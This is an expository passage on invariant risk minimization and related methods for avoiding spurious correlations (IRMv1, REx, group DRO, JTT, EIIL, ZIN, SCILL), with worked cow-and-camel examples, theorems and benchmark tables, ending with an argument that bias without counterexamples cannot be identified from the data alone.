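General position means, roughly, that each new environment adds a constraint that the others do not already imply. If the environments really differ, this fails only by exact coincidence. Two random halves of one dataset don't qualify, because they have the same distribution. Splitting a dataset by a recorded variable creates differences, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that IRM is meant to find.

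The theorem requires more environments than some problems need, and Arjovsky and colleagues call their result pessimistic for this reason. The three-variable example has d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires more than three environments, although two were enough. With the 392 input values of a Colored MNIST image and a representation of rank 10, it would require more than 421. The Colored MNIST experiment used two, but with a non-linear network, which the theorem does not cover.

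Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, raise a different objection. The theorem depends on the rank of the representation, but nothing in the IRM objective controls that rank, so the theorem does not guarantee anything about the solution IRM actually selects. They analyse that solution in a model of their own. The label y is 1 or −1, and it determines the averages of $d_c$ stable features and $d_e$ spurious ones:

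$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2I)$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ differ between environments. The model receives a mixture of all the features. If the mixture and the representation are linear, and the environments have no coincidences of the kind described above, the best invariant predictor minimizes the IRM objective if and only if the number of environments exceeds $d_e$. With 100 spurious dimensions, this takes at least 101 environments. With 100 or fewer environments, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so it scores better on the IRM objective.

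Spurious features that fail IRM's invariance test separately can pass it in combination. Suppose an animal's shape distinguishes cows from camels with 75% accuracy, and the pictures also have two spurious features, ground colour and sky brightness, each with noise of variance 1. In country A, the ground averages 1.5 for cows and −1.5 for camels, and the sky averages 0.5 and −0.5. In country B, the two features swap averages. The best weight on each feature therefore differs between the countries, so neither would pass alone. But their sum averages 2 for cows and −2 for camels in both countries, with the same variance, so the best weight on the sum is the same in both.

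| Predictor | Accuracy in A and B | Accuracy where both spurious features reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% |
| Sum of ground and sky | 92% | 8% |
| Shape and sum | 94% | 16% |

All three predictors satisfy the IRM constraint, and IRM selects the last one because it is the most accurate in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that even a predictor built only from spurious features, like the one in the second row, can satisfy the constraint and have a lower error than the best invariant predictor. Adding a third country where the ground and the sky both average 0.5 for cows would solve the problem. The sum of the two features would average 1 there and so need a different weight, and no other combination of them would satisfy the constraint in all three countries.

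*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) states similar requirements for choosing among measured variables. Leaving out a stable variable or adding a spurious one must make the relation to the label differ between environments, and spurious variables must not exactly compensate for missing stable ones.

By this count, two environments are enough when there is one spurious dimension, which is roughly the case in Colored MNIST and in Grunenwald and colleagues' texts with planted shortcuts. Hospitals that differ in scanners, patients, referral patterns and record systems are a harder case, and nobody knows how many spurious dimensions they have.

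### A predictor that only looks invariant

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each environment would also remove one degree of freedom from a non-linear predictor, but they could not prove it. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the idea fails in their model when the representation can be any function. They construct a predictor as follows:

1. In the space of spurious features, draw a ball around the average for each label in each training environment.
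2. Inside the balls, predict from the stable features alone.
3. Outside them, use all the features, as ERM would.

In many dimensions, nearly all examples from a Gaussian distribution lie at about the same distance from the centre, so a slightly larger ball contains almost everything. With spurious noise of variance 1 and a radius of $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, the fraction of training examples outside the balls is at most

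$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e\,\min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right)$$

For 1,000 spurious dimensions and ε = 1.5, the exponent uses the smaller of 0.5 and 0.25, which gives −1,000 × 0.25/8 = −31.25, so $p_\epsilon$ is about 3 in 10¹⁴. No realistic dataset would contain a single such example. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so it is practically zero. With 100 dimensions, the bound is much weaker, at 4.4%.

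In a new environment, however, almost all examples can fall outside the balls, where the predictor behaves exactly like ERM. The balls have a radius of about 38.7. Suppose there are two training environments, and therefore four balls, and the new average lies 41.9 from each centre, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations per dimension. The new average is then at least 3.2 standard deviations from the edge of each ball, so fewer than 0.1% of the new examples fall inside each ball and fewer than 0.4% inside the four balls combined. If the spurious features also reverse strongly enough, the predictor's error can exceed 97%.

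The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that the IRM penalty cannot detect it, but not that training finds it. A neural network would have to learn to switch behaviour at a boundary where it has no examples, and the theorem gives no reason why gradient descent should lead to that rather than to using the stable features everywhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to REx and related objectives, which also evaluate a predictor only on training examples.

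The construction also works only if the training environments leave most of the feature space empty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves a more hopeful result for inputs and labels with finitely many possible values. It describes the environments by a parameter, such as the share of cows on grass. If the data distribution is an analytic function of that parameter, meaning that its form on any small interval determines it everywhere, then exact invariance across almost any two environments carries over to all the others. The cow example meets this condition because the probability of each combination of animal, shape and background is a linear function of the share.

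If the dependence is merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments, indexed by a parameter between 0 and 1, in which a developer could train on every environment below 0.25 and still accept a predictor that is not invariant above it. This can happen because the distribution changes direction outside the training range, which the developer cannot detect from the training environments.

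### What IRMv1 accepts

IRMv1 replaces the full constraint with a check on whether scaling all predictions up or down would reduce the loss. Kamath and colleagues use a two-bit version of Colored MNIST to show which predictors can pass this check. The label is 1 or −1. The digit gives the wrong label with probability α in every environment, and the colour gives the wrong label with a probability that varies between environments.

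With the original error rates, the scaling check correctly leads to predicting from the digit alone. Kamath and colleagues then set α to 10% and made the colour wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The next table shows the resulting predictors' outputs when the digit indicates label 1, and the squared errors calculated from those outputs. "Exact IRM" uses the full constraint, and "scaling check" enforces the IRMv1 constraint exactly.

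| Method | Output if colour agrees | Output if colour disagrees | Error in training environments | Error when colour is wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Scaling check | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.30 and 0.33 | 0.76 |

The scaling check leads to a predictor that depends on the colour even more than ERM's does, because the check only requires the errors to cancel on average. If the colour is wrong 90% of the time, examples where both features point to the label 1 have an average label of 0, but the predictor outputs 0.96. Examples where the digit points to 1 and the colour to −1 have an average label of 0.98, but the predictor outputs 0.29. Scaling the outputs down would reduce the error on the first kind of example and increase it by the same amount on the second, so the predictor passes the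 check.

Adding more environments of the same kind does not help, because the predictor passes the check in every environment of this family. It remains the preferred solution for any number of training environments in which the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time. Increasing the penalty weight λ moves IRMv1 from the ERM solution towards this predictor, so IRMv1 relies more on colour.

All three predictors choose the label that the digit indicates, so their accuracy is 90% everywhere and only their confidence is wrong. This error matters to a doctor who acts on a predicted probability, but it would not show up in a benchmark that measures accuracy.

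Even the exact constraint can select the wrong predictor, because an invariant predictor can have different losses in different environments. In another example from the same paper, the inputs X1 and X2 take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3 times X1 given X1, and 0.3 times X2 given X2. Each input therefore gives an invariant predictor, but no predictor that combines them is invariant. A parameter θ, between −1/6 and 1/3, controls how often X2 is 0 and so gives no information about the label. The squared error is 0.94 for predicting from X1 and 0.94 + 0.18θ for predicting from X2.

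If θ is −0.1 in one training environment and −0.05 in the other, X2 has the lower error in both, at 0.922 and 0.931, and IRM selects it. In a new environment with θ = 0.3, its error is 0.994, barely below the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Requiring equal losses would prevent this failure, but as REx showed in the three-variable example, it can also lead to selecting a spurious feature when the label is noisier in some environments.

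### Getting to the solution

With finite data, training should not aim for exact invariance. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments for which the scaling check selects the digit, then changed the error rates of the digit and the colour by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. After this change, the only predictor worth considering that passed the check exactly was the one that always outputs zero. A soft penalty avoids this problem if its weight is low enough for the amount of data, but there is no established rule for choosing the weight.

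Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, studied how the optimiser affects which solution IRMv1 training reaches. In a linear problem with one stable feature, one spurious feature and two environments, the IRMv1 constraints leave four isolated solutions. One is the invariant predictor, one always outputs zero, and the other two rely on the spurious feature. One of those two has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor. When Huh and Baidya ran gradient descent from different starting points, most runs did not end at the invariant predictor.

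Part of the difficulty comes from the penalty method, whose weight would have to grow without limit to enforce the constraints exactly. Increasing the weight makes training slow and unstable. The augmented Lagrangian method adds a second term, the constraint violation multiplied by a number that training adjusts as violations accumulate, so the penalty's weight can stay fixed at a moderate value of about 10.

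Huh and Baidya propose a different constraint, MRI, a form of matching within each label that requires the average output for each label to be the same in every environment. In a linear model, its practical version is a linear constraint, so the problem has a single minimum. The constraint provably removes all spurious features if the environments outnumber the spurious dimensions and lie in general position, so 100 spurious dimensions again require 101 environments. It also requires the label frequencies and the distribution of the stable features to be the same across environments, which would rule out hospitals with very different pneumonia rates.

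The table below gives test accuracy on three image tasks for one choice of settings. In the first, a coarse wave pattern is the stable feature and a fine one is spurious. The second is Colored MNIST, and the third is a version of it in which the digit gives the right label 90% of the time.

| Method | Wave patterns | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, cleaner labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50% | 10% | 80% |
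| IRMv1, penalty method | 52% | 23% | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 77% | 66% | 91% |
| MRI, augmented Lagrangian | 86% | 65% | 90% |
| ERM on data without the spurious link | 86% | 74% | 94% |

Changing only the optimisation method raised IRMv1's accuracy by 25 to 43 points. With the penalty method, training often produced a network that gave the same output for every image. The penalty method worked in the original Colored MNIST experiment, but its success depends heavily on the settings.

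But better optimisation does not fix the objective. On the third task, IRMv1 with the augmented Lagrangian was almost as accurate in test as in training (91% and 93%), but its loss rose from 0.17 to 0.47. The network still depended slightly on colour, though too little to change most of its decisions. When the minimum itself is wrong, as in the two-bit counterexample, a better optimiser could even do harm. Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images with the counterexample's error rates, and IRMv1 did about as well as ERM, whereas the exact minimum would have done worse. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour separately, which made it more like the two-bit model.

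### When exact IRM is optimal

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the most general positive result of this kind. They split the input into a part X1, whose relation to the label is stable, and a part X2. The set of environments contains every distribution in which Y has the same distribution given X1, so X2 may depend on the label in any way at all. Neither the relations nor the representation have to be linear. They consider continuous representations and use ICP's stronger form of invariance, which concerns the whole distribution of the label and not just its average. Any solution of the exact IRM problem then has the lowest possible worst-case risk if the following conditions hold:

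- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover every value of X1.
- The representation has more dimensions than X1.
- For numerical labels with squared error, the distribution of Y given X1 has a continuous density. For classification with cross-entropy, at least two labels are possible for every value of X1.

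The main step of the proof shows why no representation that depends on X2 can be invariant over such a large set. Suppose a picture contains a blurred shape that could be a cow or a camel. In one environment, the animal is on grass if it is a cow and on sand if it is a camel, and the reverse holds in another. If the representation distinguishes grass from sand, the same feature value means "cow" in the first environment and "camel" in the second. The argument works only if both labels are possible for the same shape, which is why the last condition requires some uncertainty.

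A developer can make the representation large enough. Covering every value of X1 is harder, because the training data must already contain any stable features that appear in a new environment. If no training picture shows a cow from behind, the theorem does not apply to such pictures, whatever their background.

The first condition assumes what the earlier theorems tried to establish. Toyota and Fukumizu say that no sufficient conditions for it are known in their setting. They also assume that training solves the exact problem completely, so their result does not cover IRMv1. The result shows that the goal of IRM is sound if the training environments reveal the right invariances, but it does not address the second, third and fourth premises of the argument.

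### Computing time and sample size

Suppose the training environments do identify the stable features. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show that finding those features may still take too much computation. They assume that a certain problem, finding a few relevant variables hidden among many, is hard for every efficient algorithm. This is a conjecture, motivated by similar problems that many researchers believe to be hard. To each example they add one spurious variable:

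$$W=\mu^{(e)}\,Y+\text{noise}$$

The factor $\mu^{(e)}$ differs between environments. An exhaustive search recovers the stable direction from a moderate number of examples, but an efficient algorithm that came close to that direction would also solve a problem assumed to be hard. Two environments are enough for this result, so the difficulty does not come from having too few.

The difficulty comes from having to find the stable variables among many irrelevant ones, which are unrelated to the label in every environment and so are invariant too. The spurious variable W is easy to recognise, because its covariance with the label differs between environments. The result concerns the worst case, and Zhou and colleagues list structures that make the problem easier, such as stable and spurious features that are uncorrelated within each environment.

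They also calculate how much data the task needs, ignoring computing time. In a linear Gaussian model with d dimensions, of which k are stable, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments and γ measures how far the averages of the spurious features differ between them. This assumes that the differences cover every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or 101 for 100 spurious dimensions. Halving γ quadruples the data needed, whereas halving the number of environments only doubles it as long as enough remain. A few very different environments can therefore be worth more than many similar ones. If a spurious feature's link to the label never varies, no amount of data helps, which is the subject of the next section.

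In simulations with 20 features, 4 of them stable, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features found from 20% to 100%. Using 2,000 examples instead of 200 increased that share from 70% to 100%.

An experiment on Colored MNIST compared two identical training environments with two whose colour error rates differed by 80 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy was 23 points higher with the differing environments for IRM (84% versus 61%) and 22 points higher for ERM (76% versus 54%), so almost all of the improvement came from the data. IRM also led ERM by 7 points with identical environments, although in theory it has nothing to learn from them. Some other effect of the penalty must explain that lead.

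Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring the diversity of the training environments before blaming the algorithm. A developer computes each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, then subtracts the lowest from the highest. In the cow example, the difference is 0.2 for the background (0.6 in one country and 0.8 in the other) and 0 for the shape. Small differences across all the features suggest that collecting data from a new kind of place would help more than collecting more from the same places.

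Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, offers a guarantee for small datasets. It concerns ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the model, with E environments of N examples each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk in the new environments exceeds the training error by no more than

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2EN}}+2\sqrt2\,M\,\bar d$$

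Here β limits how much the training error can change when one environment is replaced by another, M is the largest possible loss, and $\bar d$ is the average distance between the training distributions and the new ones, measured as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A stronger penalty is supposed to reduce β and therefore the first term.

The first term cannot be right as stated. A counterexample is 100 environments with one example each, and a predictor that is right with probability 1/2 in each. Replacing one environment changes the training error by at most 0.01, so β = 0.01. The theorem behind this term then implies that the training error has probability below $e^{-5000}$ of exceeding its expected value by 0.05 or more. The true probability is about 18%, the chance of at least 55 heads in 100 coin flips.

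The second term does not depend on that step. It does not depend on the predictor either, so training cannot reduce it, as Zheng acknowledges. In the cow example, the country with 10% of cows on grass is at a distance of 0.52 from the first training country and 0.61 from the second, which makes the second term about 1.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound allows any error rate in the new country, including the background rule's 90%.

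## Biases that are unlabelled and biases that never vary

Group DRO needs group labels, and IRM needs environments that differ. A developer may have only one pooled dataset, with neither. The options then depend on whether the data contain counterexamples to the bias. In the pooled cow pictures, 15 of every 100 animals stand on the unusual background, so the problem is to find them. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, there would be no counterexamples to find. People call both situations "unknown bias", but methods that work in the first fail in the second because they rely on counterexamples.

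### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, find counterexamples through the mistakes of a first model. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited time and collect the training examples it misclassifies. Call this error set E.
2. Train a second model that counts each example in E u times and every other example once.

The second model therefore minimises

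$$u\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f(x),y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f(x),y)$$

The first stage has to stop early, because a network that fits every training example makes no mistakes and leaves E empty.

In the cow example, the first model follows the background, so E contains the cows on sand and the camels on grass. If each of these pictures is counted u times, the background rule is right on a fraction 0.85/(0.85 + 0.15u) of the weighted data, while the shape rule stays at 75%. The shape rule is more accurate once u exceeds about 1.9. But if u exceeds 17, the counterexamples carry so much weight that the most accurate rule is "grass means camel". The right range for u depends on how common the counterexamples are and how reliable the shape is, and the developer knows neither in advance.

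The next table gives worst-group accuracy on the three datasets from earlier sections and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of some demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic". Only group DRO used group labels for the training data.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
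| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The error set is a crude detector. On Waterbirds it caught 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set (compared with 1.2% of the training data). About a quarter of the set were landbirds on water, and about half were waterbirds on water, even though the ERM model in the table classified 96.3% of waterbirds on water correctly in the test. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, apparently because waterbirds are rare overall. Replacing every example in the set with a random one from the same group hardly mattered, so JTT seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups.

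Keeping the error set fixed also matters. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it every 10 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 77.1%. This may explain why JTT did better than a form of DRO that always concentrates on the examples with the highest current loss. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among those examples swung between 1% and 10% during training.

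JTT still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose u and the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data with labelled groups. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, both below the ERM figures in the table. The labelled set can be small, since 119 validation images were enough on Waterbirds, but someone has to know that the background is the problem before they can label images by it.

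### Inferring environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a first model to construct environments for an invariance method. Their procedure, EIIL, starts from a fixed reference model, usually one trained by ERM. It gives each training example i a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment e, which makes the risk in that environment a weighted average:

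$$R^e(\Phi,q)=\frac{\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i),y_i)}{\sum_i q_i(e)}$$

EIIL then adjusts the probabilities to maximize the reference model's IRMv1 gradient penalty, and so looks for the split of the data under which that model appears least invariant. Finally, it trains a new model with IRM or group DRO on the inferred environments.

If the reference model follows the background, the best split puts the animals on their usual background in one environment and all the others in the second. The background rule is then always right in the first environment and never in the second, while the shape rule is right 75% of the time in both. The background rule's accuracy differs much less between the original environments, where it is 80% and 90%. On Colored MNIST, where the two original environments are also this similar, IRM reached 68.4% test accuracy with inferred environments and 65.5% with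 the original ones, although the results varied by more than two points between runs.

On Waterbirds, group DRO with inferred environments reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. On CivilComments, the accuracies were 67.0%, 61.6% and 69.8%, in the same order. On Waterbirds, the reference model worked better if training stopped early, perhaps because networks learn easy features such as background colour first.

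Newer objectives can also use the inferred environments. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, combined EIIL with three objectives on a version of Colored MNIST. The inferred split matched the real one for more than 95% of the images. Test accuracy was 58.5% with IRM, 68.2% with group DRO and 72.6% with their own method, described later in this section.

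### When the mistakes point the wrong way

Both methods assume that the first model relies on the spurious feature. Suppose instead that the animal photographs are sharp, so that shape identifies 95% of the animals. The first model then relies on shape, and its mistakes are the few animals with misleading outlines. Splitting the data by these mistakes creates one environment where the shape rule is always right and another where it is always wrong, while the background rule is right 85% of the time in both. An invariance method would therefore keep the background and drop the shape.

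Creager and colleagues observed this reversal on Colored MNIST by changing how many labels they flipped at random. With more than 20% flipped, colour predicted the label better than the digit did, and EIIL matched or beat IRM trained on the original environments. With fewer than 10% flipped, ERM learned the digit and did well, while EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level when its reference model used only colour, but choosing that model required knowing that colour was spurious.

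Better analysis of the mistakes cannot solve this in general. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any pooled dataset of inputs and labels, a different assignment of stable and spurious features could have produced the same data. In its example, which has the same error rates as Colored MNIST, the digit matches the label 75% of the time in the pooled data and the colour matches it 85% of the time. Exactly the same pooled data could come from two environments where the digit is stable and the colour matches 80% and 90% of the time, or from two where the colour is stable and the digit matches 80% and 70% of the time.

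They also built the second dataset and tested each model after the spurious feature reversed. Learning from Failure (LfF) is similar to JTT. It trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to the examples that are hard for the biased model.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy if the digit is stable | Test accuracy if the colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
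| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Without environment labels, every method that did well on one dataset did badly on the other. EIIL succeeds on Colored MNIST because it assumes that the more predictive feature is the spurious one, which happens to be true there.

Lin and colleagues propose to infer environments from additional recorded information Z, such as the time or place of a photograph. Write H(Y | X) for the uncertainty about the label that remains once X is known, and ρ(Z) for a split of the data based on Z. Their method can identify the stable features $X_v$ under two main conditions:

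- No split based on Z makes the stable features look unstable: $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$ for every ρ.
- For each spurious feature $X_s$, some split exposes it: $H(Y\mid X_s)-H(Y\mid X_s,\rho(Z))\ge C$ for some ρ and some constant C > 0.

The cow example shows why the method must restrict the splits. The table lists how many bits of uncertainty each of three splits of the pooled data removes.

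| Split | Background | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| By country | 0.014 | 0 |
| By whether the background matches the label | 0.610 | 0 |
| By whether the shape matches the label | 0 | 0.811 |

Splitting by country makes the background look slightly unstable and does not affect how stable the shape looks. But an algorithm that can assign each example to any environment can also choose the last split, which makes the shape look even less stable than the background did. Lin and colleagues prove that such free assignment violates their first condition. EIIL avoids the last split only when its reference model relies on the background.

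Choosing Z requires some causal knowledge, because Z must vary with the bias but must not be a cause or an effect of the label. One test was to recognise smiling in CelebA portraits when smiling correlated with gender. With one recorded attribute as Z, worst-case test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ERM. Using seven attributes, including youth and eyeglasses but not gender, raised it to 67.3%, and IRM with the gender labels reached 75.0%. A second test was to classify land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the unseen region. Location worked better as Z than climate (66.1% compared with 62.5%), which Lin and colleagues attribute to climate helping to predict the land cover itself.

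More recent methods still need an assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) extends ZIN by learning the penalty weight during training, but still infers environments from recorded information when environment labels are missing.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use no such information. They criticise methods that treat simple features as spurious, because those methods fail when the task changes from recognising digits to recognising colours. Their own assumption is that the spurious feature is stronger than the stable one in the network's representation. Examples that lack the usual spurious feature then lie closer to the average of the wrong class than to that of their own. In their model, with B for the strength of the spurious feature relative to the stable one and ρ for the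 share of examples in which it matches the label, this happens when

$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2>1$$

If 85% of examples match, the spurious feature has to be about 1.2 times as strong as the stable one. Li and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by about 20% on average, so the assumption evidently suits common benchmarks. But Lin and colleagues' theorem still applies, so given the same pooled data, the method would discard the same feature whether or not it was spurious.

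### Several biases at once

Even a first model that relies on a spurious feature may reveal only one of several such features. Suppose the ground matches the animal in 95% of the pictures and the sky matches it in 80%, independently for each kind of animal. ERM then classifies by the ground even when the sky and the shape both disagree with it, because the ground gives odds of 19 to 1 and the other two together give only 4 × 3 = 12 to 1. Its mistakes therefore only separate pictures whose ground matches the animal from pictures whose ground doesn't.

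| Feature | Accuracy where the first model is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | 100% | 0% |
| Sky | 80% | 80% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% |

The sky now looks as stable as the shape. An invariance method would use both, and would go by the sky whenever the two conflict. If the sky later matched only 20% of the animals, accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, turn this into a criterion called falsity exposure. It requires that no function of the spurious features both predicts the label and has the same relation to it in every inferred group. They prove that when such a function exists, the best solution to the invariance problem uses it. In the example, the sky is one.

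Their second criterion is label balance, meaning that labels occur in the same proportions in every group. Suppose we put all pictures with grass and a cow-like sky in one group and those with sand and a camel-like sky in another. Ground and sky are constant within each group, so neither can predict the label there. But 98.7% of the first group are cows, compared with 1.3% of the second. An animal that has a cow-like shape is therefore a cow with probability 99.6% in the first group and 3.8% in the second, so shape would fail the invariance test. If we reweight each group to contain equal numbers of cows and camels, the probability is 75% in both, and shape passes.

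Chen and colleagues derive a method from this, SCILL, that works the same way. It splits the data into groups by the reference model's output until that output no longer helps predict the label within any group, then reweights the labels. If the reference model uses all the spurious features and nothing else, SCILL provably removes them, assuming that stable and spurious features are independent given the label.

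One test of SCILL used MultiNLI, where a high overlap of words between two sentences often indicates that the second follows from the first. The test data, HANS, contain pairs in which this fails. The labels in EIIL's two groups were badly unbalanced, with a ratio of one label to the other of 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. With settings chosen on ordinary validation data, ERM reached 64.9% accuracy on HANS. With IRM as the objective, EIIL reached 65.4% and SCILL 69.1%. Balancing the labels in EIIL's groups gave 63.9%, and using SCILL's groups without balancing gave 64.3%, so SCILL seems to need both its own groups and the balancing.

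On digits with two planted biases, a colour and a small patch, a stable predictor can reach at most 75% accuracy. EIIL and ERM both reached 50.6%, and SCILL reached 62.5%. When Chen and colleagues chose the settings using data from the test distribution, EIIL rose to 63.6% and SCILL to 67.5%.

The earlier paper *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) tested methods on many more biases. In its Biased MNIST task, each image is a grid of nine cells with a digit in one cell. Seven features each take a value typical of that digit in 70% of the training images: the digit's colour and position, the background colour, the texture and its colour, and the shape and colour of distracting objects. In the test data, none of these features predicts the digit. The table gives accuracy averaged over groups. For Biased MNIST, the methods that need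 bias labels received them for one bias at a time, and the figures are averages over the seven choices.

| Method | CelebA (one bias) | Biased MNIST (seven biases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 42.0% |
| Fixed group weights | 87.4% | 30.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.5% | 27.2% |
| IRMv1 | 79.8% | 38.7% |
| LfF (no bias labels) | 77.8% | 56.6% |

Group DRO and fixed weights reduced the networks' reliance on the labelled bias but not on the six hidden ones, as expected from the sky example. An image with an unusual distracting shape still has typical values for about four of its other six attributes on average, so giving such images more weight does little against the other biases.

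Labelling every attribute did not help either. Seven attributes with ten values each have ten million combinations, so most groups are empty. Group DRO got worse as Shrestha and colleagues added labels. On a set of questions about photographs, it scored 46.9% with two groups and 19.4% with 133,328, while ordinary training scored 44.8%. These results are from 2021 and used small networks, but the number of combinations grows with the number of attributes regardless of network size.

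### The two-worlds argument

All these methods need counterexamples, and their performance can drop suddenly when counterexamples become rare. Park and colleagues trained models with group DRO, using labelled groups, on versions of Colored MNIST with increasingly strong correlations between colour and label. Worst-group accuracy was 73.1% at a correlation strength of 80%, 70.7% at 95% and 38.7% at 99%.

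At 100% the data contain no counterexamples, which is case (c). Consider a dataset in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Two worlds could have produced it. In the animal world, the label names the animal in the picture. In the background world, the label names the animal that normally lives in such a place, whichever animal is in the picture. Both worlds give the same training pictures and labels, so a training procedure that receives only these data returns the same predictor f in both.

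Now show this predictor a cow on sand. The correct label is "cow" in the animal world and "camel" in the background world. Whatever f predicts is right in one world and wrong in the other. The same is true of every conflicting picture x, with correct labels $y_A(x)$ and $y_B(x)$:

$$\mathbf 1[f(x)\ne y_A(x)]+\mathbf 1[f(x)\ne y_B(x)]=1$$

The error rates in the two worlds, averaged over the same conflicting pictures, therefore add up to 100%. A method that is 90% accurate in one world is 10% accurate in the other, and no method can guarantee more than 50% accuracy in both, which is the accuracy of guessing. If training involves random choices, the result holds on average over those choices. With more than two labels, a prediction can be wrong in both worlds, so the error rates add up to at least 100%.

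The robust objectives also cannot rule out the background rule. If both the animal and the background are always clear, the shape rule and the background rule have zero loss on every training picture. The average loss, the largest group loss, the variance of the risks and the IRMv1 penalty are therefore zero for both rules, so none of these objectives distinguishes them. If some animals are blurred, the background rule has the lower loss, and the objectives favour it. Adding environments does not help if all the cows in them stand on grass.

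The two worlds are not equally plausible, because people who label pictures "cow" almost always mean the animal. A developer who is 99% sure of this should want the shape rule, with an expected error of 1% on conflicting pictures. But that confidence comes from knowing how people use the word, since the training data fit both worlds equally well.

### The three-variable example without variation

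The same happens with noisy numerical data. In the three-variable example, X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, and IRM identified X1 because the noise variance s was 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. If s = 10 in both, the ERM solution puts a weight of 1/11 on X1 and 10/11 on X2. Refitting it to either environment gives the same weights, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. Predicting from X1 alone also satisfies the constraint, but its squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the ERM solution. IRM selects the invariant predictor with the lower error, which is now the ERM solution. If X2 later becomes −Y plus noise, the squared error of this solution rises to 70.3.

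The other objectives agree with ERM for the same reason. When two environments have the same distribution, every predictor has equal risks in both, so REx has no variance to penalise and group DRO has no worse environment to focus on. The feature distributions also match already, so a penalty for mismatch has no effect. Only ICP differs, because it returns no causes in this case.

There is a second world here as well. Suppose X1 influences X2, and both influence Y:

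$$Y=\tfrac{1}{11}X_1+\tfrac{10}{11}X_2+\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{10}{11}\right)$$

With a suitable link from X1 to X2, the three variables have the same joint distribution as before. Someone could tell the two worlds apart only by intervening, for example by setting X2 at random with its usual variance of 21.

| Predictor | Error after the intervention if X2 is an effect of Y | Error after the intervention if X2 is a cause of Y |
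|---|---|---|
| ERM solution | 35.6 | 0.91 |
| X1 alone | 10 | 26.5 |

Dropping X2 is a mistake in the second world, as keeping it is in the first.

### What else could inform the learner

The argument assumes that the learner has no information besides the training data. In practice, a developer also chooses a network, a training procedure and often some extra data. Whether these choices help depends on whether the developer would have chosen differently in the other world.

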